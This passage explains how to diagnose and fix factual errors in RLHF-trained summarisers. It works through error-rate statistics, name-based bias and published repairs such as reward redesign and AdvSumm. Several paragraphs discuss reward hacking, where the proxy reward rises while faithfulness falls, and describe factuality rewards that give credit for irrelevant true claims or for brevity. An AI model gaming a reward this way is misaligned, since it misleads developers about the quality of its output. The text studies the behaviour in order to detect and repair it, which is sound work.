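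With light optimisation the reward rises and the errors fall by a quarter, which is what RLHF should do. The fall might be chance, though. If each figure rests on 1,000 claims, the standard error of the difference between 8% and 6% is

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 1000 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 1000) = 0.011

or 1.1 percentage points, so the fall of 2 points is less than two standard errors. The figures also don't show whether the remaining 6% are old errors or a mixture of old and new ones. For that, the developer has to compare the two summaries of each document.

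The rise from 6% to 14% is about six standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. Reward went up while faithfulness went down, as expected under over-optimisation. The rate is per claim, so longer summaries can't raise it just by containing more claims, but the additional claims may be about details that are easier to get wrong.

It is too early to call the result reward hacking, because the heavily optimised summaries may cover the articles so much better that careful readers prefer them despite the errors. If those readers rate them worse overall, the proxy reward has risen while true quality has fallen, which is reward hacking. Rescoring the summaries with the errors corrected would then show whether the errors raise the reward model's score or don't affect it. A second run with a changed reward would test whether the reward caused the rise in errors.

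The 5-point gap between the name groups exists before RLHF, so something earlier produced it. Because the two versions of each article differ only in the names, the summariser has amplified a bias relative to its sources. We don't know whether it has also done so relative to its training data. RLHF left the gap unchanged in percentage points. Errors rose by 8 points in both groups from the second checkpoint to the third, which suggests that the cause of the rise was unrelated to the names.

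The same figures look different as ratios. Group B's error rate is 1.9 times group A's at the first checkpoint, 2.4 times at the second and 1.4 times at the third. By that measure, light optimisation made the bias worse and heavy optimisation reduced it, although group B was better off with the light version. A report on bias should therefore give the error rates as well as the ratio.

The name effect explains only part of the errors. If group B's rate fell to group A's, the overall rate would drop by 2.5 points at every checkpoint, from 8% to 5.5% at the first and from 14% to 11.5% at the last.

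The rates for training and new documents match, which is evidence against overfitting in the summariser. This doesn't rule out overfitting in the reward model, which might have learned to favour a phrase that happened to appear in the preferred summaries in its comparisons. The results don't explain where the first 5.5% came from, why there is a name gap or which feature of the reward drove the late rise.

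### Matching the repair to the cause

In this example the developer can use the lightly optimised checkpoint straight away. That gives up some reward and avoids most of the errors, but it leaves the faulty reward model in place for the next training run.

If the reward is at fault, the lasting fix is to change what it measures. In Chen and colleagues' medical experiment, accuracy and support for the model's claims rose together once the reward required both, and levelled off after about 800 steps. Yao and colleagues took a reward that scored only an answer's structure and added a comparison with reference answers. The share of outputs classed as reward hacking fell from 42.6% to 25.5% in their 2-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 11.9% in their 32-billion-parameter model. If the preference pairs are at fault, F-DPO corrects them before training.

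More checks do not always help. When Yao and colleagues added a check for keywords about the image, the rate in the smaller model went up again, to 27.7%. A reward for factual accuracy can also be gamed. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that one such reward gave as much credit for true but irrelevant claims as for relevant ones, and that another gave credit for brevity. Before using a new reward for summaries, a developer can add a true but irrelevant sentence to a summary and see whether the score rises, then cut an important point and see whether the score falls.

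*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) compares two ways of rewarding accuracy. The first rewards a response only if a search finds no errors in it, while the second gives partial credit. The all-or-nothing reward reduced factual errors and kept responses detailed, whereas partial credit led to vaguer text. This is a little surprising, because every additional claim risks the whole reward under an all-or-nothing rule. Developers who use such a rule for summaries should still check for missing content.

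If the reward model has learned from irrelevant features of its comparisons, Miao and colleagues suggest training it to discard information that doesn't help to predict preferences. They also penalise the policy for outputs that the reward model represents internally as very different from the SFT model's. GPT-4 preferred the resulting responses to those from standard training, but this is weak evidence that they contain fewer wrong figures unless GPT-4 checked the figures.

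*AdvSumm* (Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues, 2025) tested a repair for bias from pretraining on summaries. A summariser first turns the article into a set of numbers. During fine-tuning, the method shifts these numbers slightly in the direction that would most increase the model's errors, then trains the model to produce the right summary anyway, to make it less sensitive to small changes such as a different name. On altered biographies from the collection by Ladhak and colleagues, BART's rate of false nationalities fell from 5.61% to 1.76%. It fell from 13.41% to 4.42% for Asian names and from 0.84% to 0.40% for American names.

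After the repair, BART's summaries matched the journalists' less well, with ROUGE-1 falling from 43.5 to 40.0, and the rate for Asian names was still 11 times the American one, down from 16 times. Flan-T5, which already made few such errors, barely changed (0.76% to 0.72%).

Developers can also change the training text. *Rewriting History* (2025) swapped the pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions, which reduced gender bias in both model sizes it tested. It measured the bias on single sentences, so we don't know whether summaries would improve as much.

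If the summariser has overfitted, the obvious fix is stopping training earlier, which worked for Gekhman and colleagues in question answering. Faulty reference summaries need filtering or rewriting. Two versions of BART fine-tuned on different data showed a threefold difference in unsupported names, which suggests that better references could help a lot. If resampling points to failed retrieval, an instruction to stick to the facts is worth trying first, since it corrected some such errors in Simhi and colleagues' experiments.

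After any repair, the developer should repeat all the tests, not just the one that revealed the fault. The program that replaced unsupported names and numbers in BART's summaries nearly eliminated one kind of hallucination but greatly increased another.

The Harwick summary is a hallucination because the article supports neither the 3 million pounds nor the unanimous vote. To find out whether bias amplification, reward hacking or overfitting contributed, someone would have to run the other tests on the model that wrote the summary.
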